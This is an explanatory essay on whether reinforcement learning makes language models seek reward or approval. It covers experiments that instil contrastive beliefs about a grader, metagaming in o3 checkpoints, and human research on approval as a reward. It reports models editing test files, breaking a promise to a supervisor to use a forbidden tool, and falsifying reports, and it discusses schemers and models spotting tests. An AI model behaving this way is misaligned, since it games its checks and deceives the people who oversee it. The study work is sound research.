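The last term is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the answer more probable. The score, r, minus a baseline, b, determines how far the parameters move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. The model does not receive r as input. Reward therefore strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring answer. If a habit of praising essays produced it, training strengthens that habit, even if the model has no wish for a high score.

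Under Turner's demanding definition, an agent that earns reward for eating pizza is a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. He argued in an essay that deep reinforcement learning would not make agents care primarily about reward in this sense. In 2023 he added that the essay concerns "model-free" methods, which reinforce actions directly instead of using a model of the world to plan them. PPO, a widely used algorithm, is one of these methods.

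Carlsmith agrees that the training process does not determine a model's goals, but he still finds it natural to expect goals close to reward, for two reasons. First, such goals lead to highly rewarded behaviour, especially in a model that understands its training. Second, other goals will sometimes conflict with reward, and developers can look for those conflicts. For example, they could put a curious model in situations where following its curiosity earns a low score, and so train the curiosity away.

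A second reply to Turner is that a language model learns the concepts of a reward and a rater from text before reinforcement learning begins. An agent that starts from nothing has neither concept, so its early successes can't come from thinking about rewards or raters. But if a language model sometimes reasons about what a rater would like, and this produces high-scoring answers, the update rule can strengthen that reasoning like any other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts that badly specified rewards will lead to "situationally-aware reward hacking" once models understand their situation.

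Turner has since accepted much of this. He no longer endorses his argument that reward-seeking would have trouble getting started, and he considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022. But he still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce reward-seeking spontaneously. He distinguishes it from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring answer. Flattering a rater would count as specification gaming unless the model did it for the sake of the reward.

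This leaves a narrower disagreement over how often a model considers its grader at the start of training and how much doing so helps. If training affects ways of thinking as it affects agreement, a given amount of training will do little to strengthen one that the starting model almost never uses.

### Approval or the score itself

Even if training gives a model a goal tied to the grading process, that goal need not be approval. Carlsmith notes that the parts of this process are tightly correlated during training, so the goal could concern the raters' judgments, the reward model's output or a number in a database. These goals could lead to very different behaviour later.

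Cotra's argument also implies that training favours aiming for the reward model's score over aiming for raters' approval. Reward models sometimes misjudge what raters like. On those prompts, a model that aimed for the raters' real approval would lose to one that aimed for the score, just as honesty loses when raters make mistakes. Redwood Research makes a similar argument about different kinds of reward, which is that when two goals conflict, training favours the one closer to whatever determines which behaviour it reinforces.

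The difference matters for users because a model that cared about its score would flatter them only if it believed flattery would raise that score.

### When several motives fit equally well

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (2025) offers a way to compare these possibilities without assuming that any of them must prevail. They treat a motive as a pattern in an AI's thinking that competes with other patterns for influence over its later behaviour. A motive gains influence if the actions it leads to in training cause training to preserve it.

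Three groups of motives can earn reward in training about equally well. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, continued influence over the model's behaviour, or something close to these. Schemers pursue them as a means to a long-term goal. Kludges are collections of narrower motives, such as approval-earning habits, that happen to produce the rewarded behaviour. In the ideal case, all three behave alike in training, so reward does not favour any of them. Which one develops then depends on what Redwood Research calls "implicit priors", the other factors that make some motives more likely to arise or last.

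Another of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments illustrates how a prior can affect which goal an agent learns. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, but the agent chose the gem in 89% of runs, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Some feature of the network or the training method must have favoured colour.

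Reward can overcome a prior against a goal if the competing goals lead to different behaviour on the training prompts. Carlsmith points out that even if unwanted goals outnumber the wanted one by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, a hundred updates that each halve the number of remaining goals would be enough to single out the wanted one. But if habits and a goal of approval produce the same answers in training, the updates won't change the odds between them.

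Researchers disagree about which motives the priors favour. If a general motive has an advantage over narrow habits, both fitness-seekers and schemers would be favoured over kludges. Carlsmith gives some weight to a counting argument for schemers, which is that a model with almost any long-term goal could seek reward as a means to it, while only one kind of goal makes reward an end in itself.

Schemers also have to work out why reward serves their real goal. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith estimates that this extra reasoning might use 0.1% of a model's computation, while a simpler final goal might save at most 0.0001% of its parameters. He therefore guesses that the extra reasoning counts against schemers more than the simpler goal counts in their favour. Redwood Research suggests that reasoning that never affects behaviour in training might gradually disappear, leaving a model that seeks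 reward for its own sake. These are guesses about how networks work, and none measures how likely kludges are.

Developers may also be able to change which motives score well. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, partly because of inoculation prompting. If the training prompt asks for the answer raters will like best, a model that follows instructions gives that answer too. It then scores as well as a model that seeks approval, so seeking approval no longer has the advantage described in Cotra's third premise.

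*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges a large gap in the selection model, which leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. That reflection might turn out to be the main cause of those motives. Motives could also change during use, particularly if AI systems gain better memory and communicate with one another.

### What each account predicts for an unrelated task

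Suppose a model that was never trained on application forms fills in a college application and uploads the documents, but one upload fails. It then has to report to the applicant.

If Cotra's argument is right and a model aims at approval or reward, how it reports a failed task should depend on what it thinks the grader can see and will like. It would admit the failure when a log would reveal it, and claim success when nobody could check and a clean report would score well. If the model knew all this and admitted the failure just as often in both cases, that would count against the argument. Redwood Research also describes an "honest test", in which developers offer a model full control over its own training in an isolated setting. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum. A refusal would be weaker evidence, since the model might not believe the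 offer.

On Turner's view, the model would do whatever training had strengthened. If cheerful reports had scored well, it might report success out of habit, whether or not anyone could check. Turner has said his prediction would be wrong if, after ordinary reinforcement learning, a model chose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it. A model could adjust every report to its grader's tastes without meeting this standard, so evidence that models track their graders could support Cotra's view without refuting Turner's.

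The selection model does not predict a particular report, because two AI models with the same training record might report differently depending on which motive produced it. It would count against the selection model if AI models regularly kept a motive that had clearly earned less reward than available alternatives, such as plain honesty on prompts where raters prefer to be misled. Even then, its defenders could attribute the result to reflection or a strong prior, so the selection model is hard to refute without measuring the priors independently.

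Cotra warns that the most obvious evidence may never settle the dispute. Developers often train away a fault and see similar faults disappear from other tests. One would expect this whether the model had learned to behave better or to anticipate what the tests reward.

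## Tests of whether models track what their grader wants

Suppose a user asks for a short program, and an automatic check will score whatever the model writes. One model writes the program it predicts will help the user, while another writes the program it predicts will score well. If the check rewards programs that help users, both models write the same program, and an observer couldn't tell them apart even after watching them on a thousand similar tasks.

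The two models would behave differently if they believed that the grader and the user wanted different things. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a test based on this idea. It measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers change a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. Another AI model writes thousands of style guides, news articles, meeting transcripts and other texts that all treat a certain claim as true. The model under test learns to predict these texts, as a base model does with ordinary text, and afterwards tends to act as if the claim were true. In one transcript, a speaker explains that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks double quotation marks reflect the company's core values.

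The claims concern programming style, where neither option is more correct. For example, a Python program can build a list with a for-loop, which adds items one at a time, or with a list comprehension, which does the same job in a single expression. The test has four steps:

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. Train a second copy on documents in which the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
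3. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences.
4. Compare how often the two copies use comprehensions.

Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half about each party, with the two halves matched for length. The researchers kept the documents focused on what each party prefers, because if the documents had shown AI models adopting a style, the model under test could have copied that style regardless of who preferred it.

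The result is a difference in log-odds:

gap = log-odds of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − log-odds of comprehensions when users prefer them

If, hypothetically, the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 40%, the gap in log-odds would be about 1.8 in the grader's favour. Log-odds make different styles easier to compare, because a model that already uses comprehensions 95% of the time has little room to use them more.

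Højmark and colleagues also tested whether models used single or double quotation marks, and whether they caught errors or let the program stop. Besides documents about the grader and users, they wrote some about OpenAI's leadership and about a fictional European law on programming style, which they expected to have little influence.

### Why the grader needs an opponent

A simpler test would give the model documents about only one party's preference. The researchers tried this on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party. The models changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the test could not identify the party each model was trained to please.

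The models' written reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had learned from the documents that a European regulation required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it used comprehensions.

A toy formula shows how this inference defeats the test. Let w₁ be the weight that a model gives to the grader's wishes and w₂ the weight it gives to users' wishes. Suppose that learning one party's preference also leads the model to infer, with strength k, that the other party shares it. Reversing the grader's preference in the documents then changes the log-odds of using comprehensions by

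change = 2(w₁ + k · w₂)

If k is 1, documents about users produce exactly the same change, even when the model gives one party far more weight than the other. When the documents give the two parties opposite preferences, the model has nothing left to infer, and the result becomes

gap = 2(w₁ − w₂)

The gap now depends on which party the model gives more weight. Because it is still only a comparison, a gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or gives both the same large weight.

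### Stating the preferences in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tried writing the conflicting preferences into the prompt, which takes much less work than using the documents. This worked well on models explicitly instructed to favour one party. Without such instructions, some models treated the stated preferences as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, wrote that the grader's preference might be a "trap".

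Small changes to the prompt could also reverse the result. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over users by 40 percentage points and over OpenAI's leadership by 19. After the researchers added a one-line label designed to make models think about testing, it slightly favoured users and leadership over the grader, by 5 and 9 points respectively.

They concluded that the prompt version can detect reward-seeking but can't measure how reward-seeking changes during training. One reason they gave was that it didn't show the increase they expected between early and late checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, while the document version did. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since the test is supposed to establish whether there was an increase. The prompt version's sensitivity to small changes is a better reason to distrust it.

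### Models trained to please a known party

To check the document version, the researchers trained three models with known aims. They told gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to act for the grader, for users or for OpenAI's leadership in tasks where the three parties' wishes conflicted. They kept the attempts in which it did so, rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be the model's own aim, and trained the model on the results.

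All three models passed on short programming tasks. For example, the two copies of the grader-pleasing model differed by 81 percentage points in their use of comprehensions when the grader and users had opposite preferences. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models also favoured the right party on three other sets of tasks.

The user-pleasing model, however, slightly favoured the grader over users on average on those three sets. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training moved the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks. They also say that this model had learned its aim less firmly than the others. When asked directly, it put users first 82% of the time, while the others named their own parties 94% and 99% of the time.

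Its behaviour makes that last explanation less convincing. In 54 new trials where it had to act on conflicting wishes, it followed users 72% of the time. The other two models followed their own parties 67% and 70% of the time. So a model can act for users fairly reliably in one kind of task and still show a gap in the grader's favour in another. The test seems better at detecting whether training has moved a model towards a party than at identifying which party the model puts first.

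### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities. None of the checkpoints had received safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each, covering three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They gave the copies 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten sets involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but they scored only the style of the code.

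Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Under the researchers' statistical model, the probability of an increase was above 99.9% for each comparison. The gaps between the other parties changed much less.

The increase was clear on the short programming tasks, but the evidence was mixed on a set of realistic programming exercises and on one set of ethical dilemmas. On those dilemmas, models probably sided with the grader over users less often.

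Later checkpoints may simply have used the documents more. They mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning. On the ten sets with ethical conflicts, the rate rose from about 1% to 11% in the longest fifth of the reasoning. The small changes in the gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, because in the toy formula, doubling every weight doubles a large gap but leaves a gap near zero almost unchanged.

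The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only outputs in which the model recalled the documents correctly. The average gap in the grader's favour still grew, but this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs on any of the ten sets, and none on several. Better use of the documents probably explains some of the increase, but too few outputs remained to show how much.

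### Honesty that depends on the grader

Programming style is harmless, so the researchers also tested whether beliefs about the grader affected honesty. In one task, the model needed a file-editing tool to finish a program, but it could get the access it needed only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who insist on honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

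The table shows how often the early and late checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 in the late one. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would have produced similar rates of broken promises under both beliefs. The late checkpoint followed the grader's preference whether it favoured honesty or dishonesty, even though being honest in the first case meant going against OpenAI's leadership.

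In a transcript the researchers selected as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments. It then worked out that keeping its promise would make the grader's tests fail, so it made the promise and used the tool anyway.

Before training on any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time. It may already have assumed that graders reward finished work. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. The same contrast between checkpoints appeared in a second task, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

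### Models trained to exploit their tests

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem.

Training on exploitable tests might teach a model only a single trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, and the model might not represent a grader at all. Such a model should have no particular reason to write comprehensions because a grader likes them. Yet on short programming tasks, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained on exploitable tests. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

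The documents did not mention editing test files, so these increases suggest that the training taught the models something broader than one way of cheating. The ranking of the two models also matches Redwood's separate impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The absolute figures for Kimi K2.5 are harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leaders, which may have little relevance to another company's model.

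The 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b came from a model that OpenAI had released to the public, so a preference for the grader is not limited to unfinished checkpoints or models that researchers have trained to cheat.

### What models write about their graders

Some models write about graders even without any invented documents. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story a task presents. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work.

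Metagaming became more common during the same part of o3's training, both in tests of ability and in tests of whether the model behaves as intended. In the second kind, the share of outputs in which o3 recognised such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stage of training included no such tasks, so the reasoning transferred to unfamiliar settings. Metagaming also increased in a task where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer outputs alone do not explain the rise.

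The reasoning also depended on the incentives in the task. In one test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment. Its awareness of being tested rose over training in this version, but not when scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment.

Safety training had uneven effects on metagaming. In the task about falsifying reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of outputs to 2.7% between the late checkpoint and the deployed model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%, and in the test about blocked deployment it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the large drop means the model acts well for better reasons or has stopped writing down its metagaming.

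*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* shows a similar pattern. The released o3 scored lower than two earlier checkpoints, probably because of safety training. But OpenAI's researchers have also seen reasoning about reward increase again when they gave safety-trained models more capabilities training.

Anthropic describes related behaviour in its system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models. According to Højmark and colleagues, early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and shaped their answers to fit. A monitor of the model's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

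When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of a grader in a newer model, Claude Fable 5, the model's training reward fell, which shows that the representation affected its behaviour. But the effects were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the presentation habits that graders encourage, according to passages from the system card quoted in a discussion of Højmark and colleagues' work. The representation was also less active in deployment than in training.

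In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) classify Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. A model can detect that a grader will score its work and still do what the user asked.

### Reward-seeking in some settings and reflexes in others

The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that many of the faults people meet in everyday use look more like reflexes than attempts to get reward. For example, Claude Opus will readily agree that a particular user dislikes work that only appears successful, then keep producing such work. A model trying to satisfy that user, or even to satisfy a careless judge of the user's satisfaction, should have changed its behaviour.

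The essay accepts that models can adapt to what they believe a grader wants, citing results from Højmark and colleagues, but argues that this depends on context and that only some everyday uses are likely to bring it out. One of the researchers replied that models also cheat fairly regularly in ordinary coding work. But regular cheating could be a reflex rather than a response to what the model thinks its grader wants. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether the cheating stops.

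The type of grader may matter too. A commenter on the essay suggests that when the grading criteria are complicated and the task looks realistic, a model can't easily predict what will score well, so its best strategy may be to do sensible work for the user. What passes a set of unit tests is often easier to predict. Human raters are probably less predictable than unit tests, but a model might easily learn any preference they have for agreement.

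Højmark and colleagues similarly suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback may be most aware during conversation of what earns reward, while a model trained on automatically checked code may be most aware of it when programming. They chose to test programming because it offers clear clues about grading and because developers train models heavily on it, so reward-seeking should be unusually easy to find there.

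### From automatic graders to human approval

None of these experiments trained a model on raters' approval and then tested whether it tracked what raters liked. The experiments on o3 examined a part of its training that aimed to improve its abilities and relied mostly on automatic grading. Redwood's models learned from unit tests, and the grader in the invented documents was an automatic code checker. The results support the claim that reinforcement learning can make a model track its grader, but they leave open whether training on approval does the same.

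The test can show that a model tracks what its grader wants, as Cotra's argument predicts, but not whether it does so as a final goal or as a means to something else.

The evidence that reward-seeking grew during training comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training method repeatedly to get reliable results, so if the test found nothing in a new model, the documents might be the reason. More capable models might also recognise the documents as fake. The researchers searched about 80,000 outputs for signs of this and found only one that raised the possibility that the information was false. But a search of written reasoning would miss doubts that a model did not write down.

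In a discussion of Højmark and colleagues' work, one author said the same technique could be used to study sycophancy. Researchers could start with two versions of a model, one with approval-based training and one without. They would train copies of each on documents in which raters reward blunt criticism while users want praise, and other copies on documents with those preferences reversed. They could then compare the copies' feedback on essays, and their reports on file conversions or other work that no rater had scored.

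A model that praises work out of habit should keep doing so with either set of documents. A model that tracks what raters want should become blunter when it believes they reward bluntness, and comparing its responses to scored and unscored work would show how far this extends. A model that sought users' approval instead would shift in the opposite direction.

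## How social approval shapes human behaviour

Some people praise every draft a colleague shows them. They may do it out of habit, because colleagues have responded well to praise before, or because they want the colleague to like them. Psychologists have studied both possibilities, mostly in separate experiments. A researcher can show that approval shapes behaviour just by saying "good" whenever people do a particular thing and counting how often they do it again. Showing that people want approval takes further evidence, such as that they work harder for it after going without, or change what they do when the old behaviour stops pleasing anyone.

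### Approval as a learned reward

In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; online edition, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), the American behaviourist B. F. Skinner explained how approval comes to influence behaviour. He used the term "reinforcers" for events that make people or animals more likely to repeat what they just did. Food and water have this effect without training, so Skinner called them primary reinforcers. Other events acquire the same effect by regularly coming before a primary reinforcer. For example, a pigeon that always hears a click before its food arrives will learn to peck for the click.

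The strength of a learned reinforcer of this kind depends on how much the animal needs what it has been paired with. A click that has only ever come before food has little effect on a pigeon that has just eaten. But a signal that has come before food, water and warmth will probably still work, because the animal is likely to lack at least one of them at any given time. Skinner calls such a signal a generalised reinforcer.

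Approval becomes a generalised reinforcer through everyday interactions with other people. They can reward us only if they are paying attention, so their attention becomes somewhat reinforcing first. They also tend to reward only behaviour they approve of, so a smile or a "That's right" comes to signal that something good may follow. For example, when a child asks politely for a drink, her father smiles and gives it to her. On other days, his smile comes before a game or help with a shoe.

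Suppose that at any moment this child has a 20% chance of being thirsty, a 30% chance of needing help and a 40% chance of wanting company, and that these are independent. A signal linked only with drinks would matter to her 20% of the time. A smile linked with all three matters whenever she has at least one of the needs:

1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 66%

Real children have many more than three needs, so approval should work on them nearly all the time. This is why Skinner expects it to shape behaviour in so many situations.

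Approval works in the same way as money, but it is much harder to see. In *Verbal Behavior*, B. F. Skinner remarks that it may be "little more than a nod or a smile". People often miss it or can't tell what earned it, so their efforts succeed only some of the time. Such behaviour tends to persist, and Skinner uses this to explain why an artist keeps working for professional approval that rarely comes.

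Approval eventually reinforces behaviour even when nothing else follows it. Skinner compares this to a miser who would rather starve than spend his money. On this account, a person can come to want approval for its own sake, although they first wanted it for what it brought, such as drinks and shoes. A reinforcer is called "generalised" because it is linked to many needs, but Browning warns against assuming that attention, affection or school grades work alike on everyone.

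### Approval as an inborn reward

Skinner did not think people inherit a need for approval. He argued that approval had not existed long enough for such a need to evolve, and that its signs vary too much between groups. A desire can also be strong and lasting without being inborn. He noted that the love of money can seem as basic as the need for approval, yet anyone can watch a child learn to value money.

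His argument about time looks weak, because our ancestors lived in groups long before they were human. The variety of signs is also inconclusive, because people might have to learn that a nod means approval in one place and a slap on the back means it in another, without having to learn to enjoy being approved of.

In *The Need to Belong* (1995), the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued that people have an inborn drive to form and keep a few lasting, caring relationships. Groups offered our ancestors food, protection and mates, so evolution would have favoured people who minded being left out. Baumeister and Leary proposed several tests of whether a motive is fundamental, including whether it appears in every culture and whether people suffer when they can't satisfy it. If belonging is such a motive, people should also seek fewer new relationships once they have enough, and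 a new relationship should be able to replace a lost one. The need to belong differs slightly from a need for approval, since a person with two close friends might feel they belong and care little what strangers think.

Leary's sociometer theory treats self-esteem as a gauge of how much other people value us. In a 1995 experiment, Leary and colleagues told students that they would work either in a group or alone. Some believed that the other students had decided this, and others believed that it was random. Students who were left out thought less of themselves if they believed the others had rejected them, but not if they believed it was random. In later experiments, people who said their self-esteem did not depend on approval reacted to rejection about as strongly as everyone else.

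In *Social drives 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who writes about how the brain's reward system might work, proposes that an inborn brain circuit, or "innate drive", produces a reward signal when a person believes that friends or people they admire think well of them. In his account, this signal, which he calls Approval Reward, makes people want credit for helping and dread blame.

Believing that someone approves of us is enough to produce the reward. If someone realises an hour late that a puzzling remark was a compliment, they feel the reward then, even if they are alone. Byrnes uses the same mechanism to explain why people often follow a norm when nobody will find out. He suggests they do so because the situation feels like earlier ones in which somebody did find out. The brain circuit he proposes is a hypothesis, and neuroscientists have not identified the groups of neurons it would need.

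Byrnes and Skinner disagree about why the desire for approval lasts. Skinner thinks approval can stay rewarding long after it stops leading to anything else. Byrnes argues that the brain unlearns a desire once it no longer predicts reward, so a lifelong desire for approval needs a lasting source of reward. He thinks this source is inborn and that approval triggers it directly.

It is hard to tell whether people are born wanting approval or learn to want it because it leads to other things, as Skinner's account holds. Every infant depends on people whose attention comes before food and comfort, so everyone has the history that his account requires. Finding that people everywhere want approval therefore doesn't show that they were born wanting it. Animal experiments come closer to separating the two explanations. In the 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys a wire model that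 supplied milk and a soft cloth one that did not. The monkeys spent most of their time on the cloth one, so their attachment can't have come from feeding alone. But this shows a desire for physical comfort, which is very different from wanting others to think well of you.

### Murmurs, nods and agreement

The psychologist Joel Greenspoon ran the best-known experiments on approval as a reinforcer. In his 1955 study, *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds*, participants said all the words they could think of for 50 minutes, according to EBSCO's *Verbal Conditioning*. With some of them, the experimenter murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun. These participants said more than twice as many plural nouns as those who heard no murmur.

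Greenspoon also asked participants afterwards what they had noticed, and left out those who had spotted the connection between the murmur and their words. The result therefore looked like pure habit, because the remaining participants had used one kind of word more often in response to a murmur, apparently without deciding to please the experimenter.

A replication at Harvard, *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, found a similar effect but cast doubt on that reading. Student experimenters visited fellow students in their rooms. Half of the experimenters responded to the chosen kind of word with "mmm-hmm" or "good", and the other half visibly wrote the words down. Thirteen of 14 participants used plural nouns more often, with a median increase of 95%. But when questioned, 12 of the 14 mentioned the spoken responses or the writing. Of those 12, six correctly named the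 kind of word the experimenter had encouraged, two named part of it or something close to it, and four could not name it.

One participant said the experimenter had liked nouns for a while and then stopped caring. Remarks like this suggest that people were working out what would please him and doing it. But another participant said more of the words the experimenter wrote down even though he thought being written down was bad, which doesn't fit that explanation.

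*The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (Verplanck, 1955) tested the method outside the laboratory. Student experimenters held ordinary conversations with 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, who did not know they were in an experiment. For 10 minutes, the experimenters agreed with or paraphrased every statement of opinion, such as one beginning "I think". In the periods before and after, the experimenters did neither, or openly disagreed. One group had these conditions in the opposite order, so that the passage of time could not explain the result.

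| Group | First 10 minutes | Second 10 minutes | Third 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 speakers | No response: 32% | Agreement or paraphrase: 56% | Silence or disagreement: 33% |
| 7 speakers | Agreement: 57% | Silence: 30% | Agreement: 60% |

The figures are the median share of statements that were opinions. All 24 speakers gave a larger share of opinions when the experimenter responded to those opinions, and none showed any sign of knowing why. Some became angry when the experimenter stopped agreeing. Repeating the speaker's opinion worked as well as agreeing with it, although less consistently, so attention without approval may have been enough.

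These numbers may be unreliable, because the experimenters were students on a course about learning who counted opinions by their own judgment while keeping a conversation going. Azrin, Holz and colleagues (1973), in *The control of the content of conversation through reinforcement*, returned to Verplanck's procedure and questioned whether data students collected this way could be trusted. Greenspoon's effect was also sometimes hard to reproduce. *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior* describes a laboratory class in which most attempts to reproduce it failed.

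### The dispute over noticing

*The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning* (Dixon, 1966) describes how psychologists argued over whether people had really failed to notice that the murmurs followed plural nouns. When Don Dulany repeated Greenspoon's experiment, nobody worked out that exact rule, but some participants concluded that the murmur meant they should stay in the same category. Someone who says "rubies", hears "mmm-hmm" and goes on to "diamonds" and "emeralds" will produce plural nouns without thinking about plurals. The participants who had formed this idea about categories clearly increased their use of plural nouns, whereas those with no idea about the experiment used no more than people who heard no murmurs.

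In a later experiment by Dulany, participants' performance correlated 0.36 with what they thought would earn the murmur, 0.57 with what they thought the experimenter wanted them to say, and 0.71 with what they intended to say. This pattern fits the idea that people were acting on a plan much better than the idea that the murmur was strengthening words directly.

Levin found that people who reported nothing in a short interview often reported the connection in a longer one. Short interviews might miss what people know, or long ones might help people work out an explanation they did not have during the experiment, which is roughly how Greenspoon replied.

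Dixon and Oakes gave some participants a demanding colour-naming task during the pauses between trials to make it harder for them to think. These participants changed as much as the others, but how much they changed was no longer significantly linked to what they could report. So the change did not seem to depend on working out a rule during the pauses.

Later evidence has mostly favoured those who doubt that people can learn from rewards without awareness. Leftwich, Nawas and Siegel, in *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning*, measured awareness more objectively than by interview and found improvement only in participants who were aware of the connection between their responses and the rewards. Lieberman (1998), in *Reinforcement without awareness*, notes that most studies with adequate checks had failed to find learning without awareness. But he and his colleagues did report it in two studies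 with rigorous checks, in which rewards depended on how loudly people spoke. A more recent test used cues that people could not consciously see, a stricter condition than failing to work out a rule. Skora and colleagues (2023) found evidence against such learning, according to *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

If most participants did notice, the murmur experiments are less clearly about habit than Greenspoon believed. A participant who knows that the experimenter likes plural nouns, and supplies them, is responding to what the experimenter wants, but he may do so because he thinks this is the task he agreed to do. Lack of awareness would not prove habit either, since a person can want approval without being able to say which words bring it. To separate habit from the desire for approval, an experimenter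 would have to vary how much participants wanted approval while keeping the murmurs the same.

### Whether people can run short of approval

In 1958, Jacob Gewirtz and Donald Baer gave children different amounts of social contact and then measured how well praise worked. According to St. Cloud State University's *Behavioral Principles*, one group first spent 20 minutes alone, another spent 20 minutes with a friendly adult who often praised them, and a third had no special treatment. The children then dropped marbles into either of two holes, and an adult praised them for using one of the holes.

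Praise changed the children's choices most after isolation and least after plenty of praise, much as hunger makes food more valuable. This is some evidence against the idea that approval works regardless of any particular need, because the children seemed to need approval or company itself. It is also better evidence that people want approval than anything in the murmur experiments, since all the children heard the same kind of praise in the test and differed only in their earlier experience.

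Being left alone in a strange room can also frighten a child, and some psychologists argued that the effect came from mild anxiety, which might make children pay closer attention to any reward. *The Effect of Brief Social Deprivation on Social and Nonsocial Reinforcement* (1963) describes a guessing game with 49 first-grade boys in which one choice was right more often than the other. Only the boys who had been without company and then received social rewards learned to favour the better choice, picking it either about as often as it was right or every time. If isolation had simply made boys more alert, it should also have helped those who received other rewards.

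A later study of 40 third-grade children complicated the comparison between approval and hunger. In *Person specificity of the "social deprivation-satiation effect"*, an adult said "good" either twice or 16 times during a 10-minute task. The children then did a learning task in which either the same adult or a stranger said "good" for correct answers. The word had less effect on children who had already heard it 16 times, but only when the same adult said it.

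If the 16 "goods" had satisfied a general appetite for approval, a stranger's praise should have lost some of its effect too. The children may instead have learned that the adult who praised them said "good" all the time, so hearing it gave them little information. *Effects of informational input on the "social deprivation-satiation effect"* proposes a similar explanation, that children judge what an adult's praise is worth from how the adult has been using it.

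Gewirtz and Baer's result might have the same cause, because children who had heard constant praise had less to learn from hearing more. This explains the effect of isolation less well, though. Baumeister and Leary's theory is also harder to test this way than it seems, because they expected lasting relationships to satisfy the need for belonging, and 20 minutes with a friendly stranger isn't a lasting relationship.

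### Likes and shares

Social media platforms count approval automatically, so experimenters can't misjudge or misreport it. Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021) tested whether people respond to likes as animals respond to food. They analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on forums about subjects such as gardening and fashion.

Models of how fast a hungry rat presses a lever weigh two costs. Working quickly takes more effort, but waiting means missing rewards. In a simple version for social media, let t be the wait before the next post, C a constant for effort, and R the average rate at which likes arrive. Then

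cost = C / t + R · t

The best wait is t = √(C / R), so it halves when likes arrive four times as fast. Lindström and colleagues found that models based on this idea described people's posting well, and that people posted sooner after periods with more likes. Because popular people might post more often anyway, the researchers also ran an experiment with 176 participants on an imitation platform where they controlled the number of likes. Participants again posted sooner when they received more likes.

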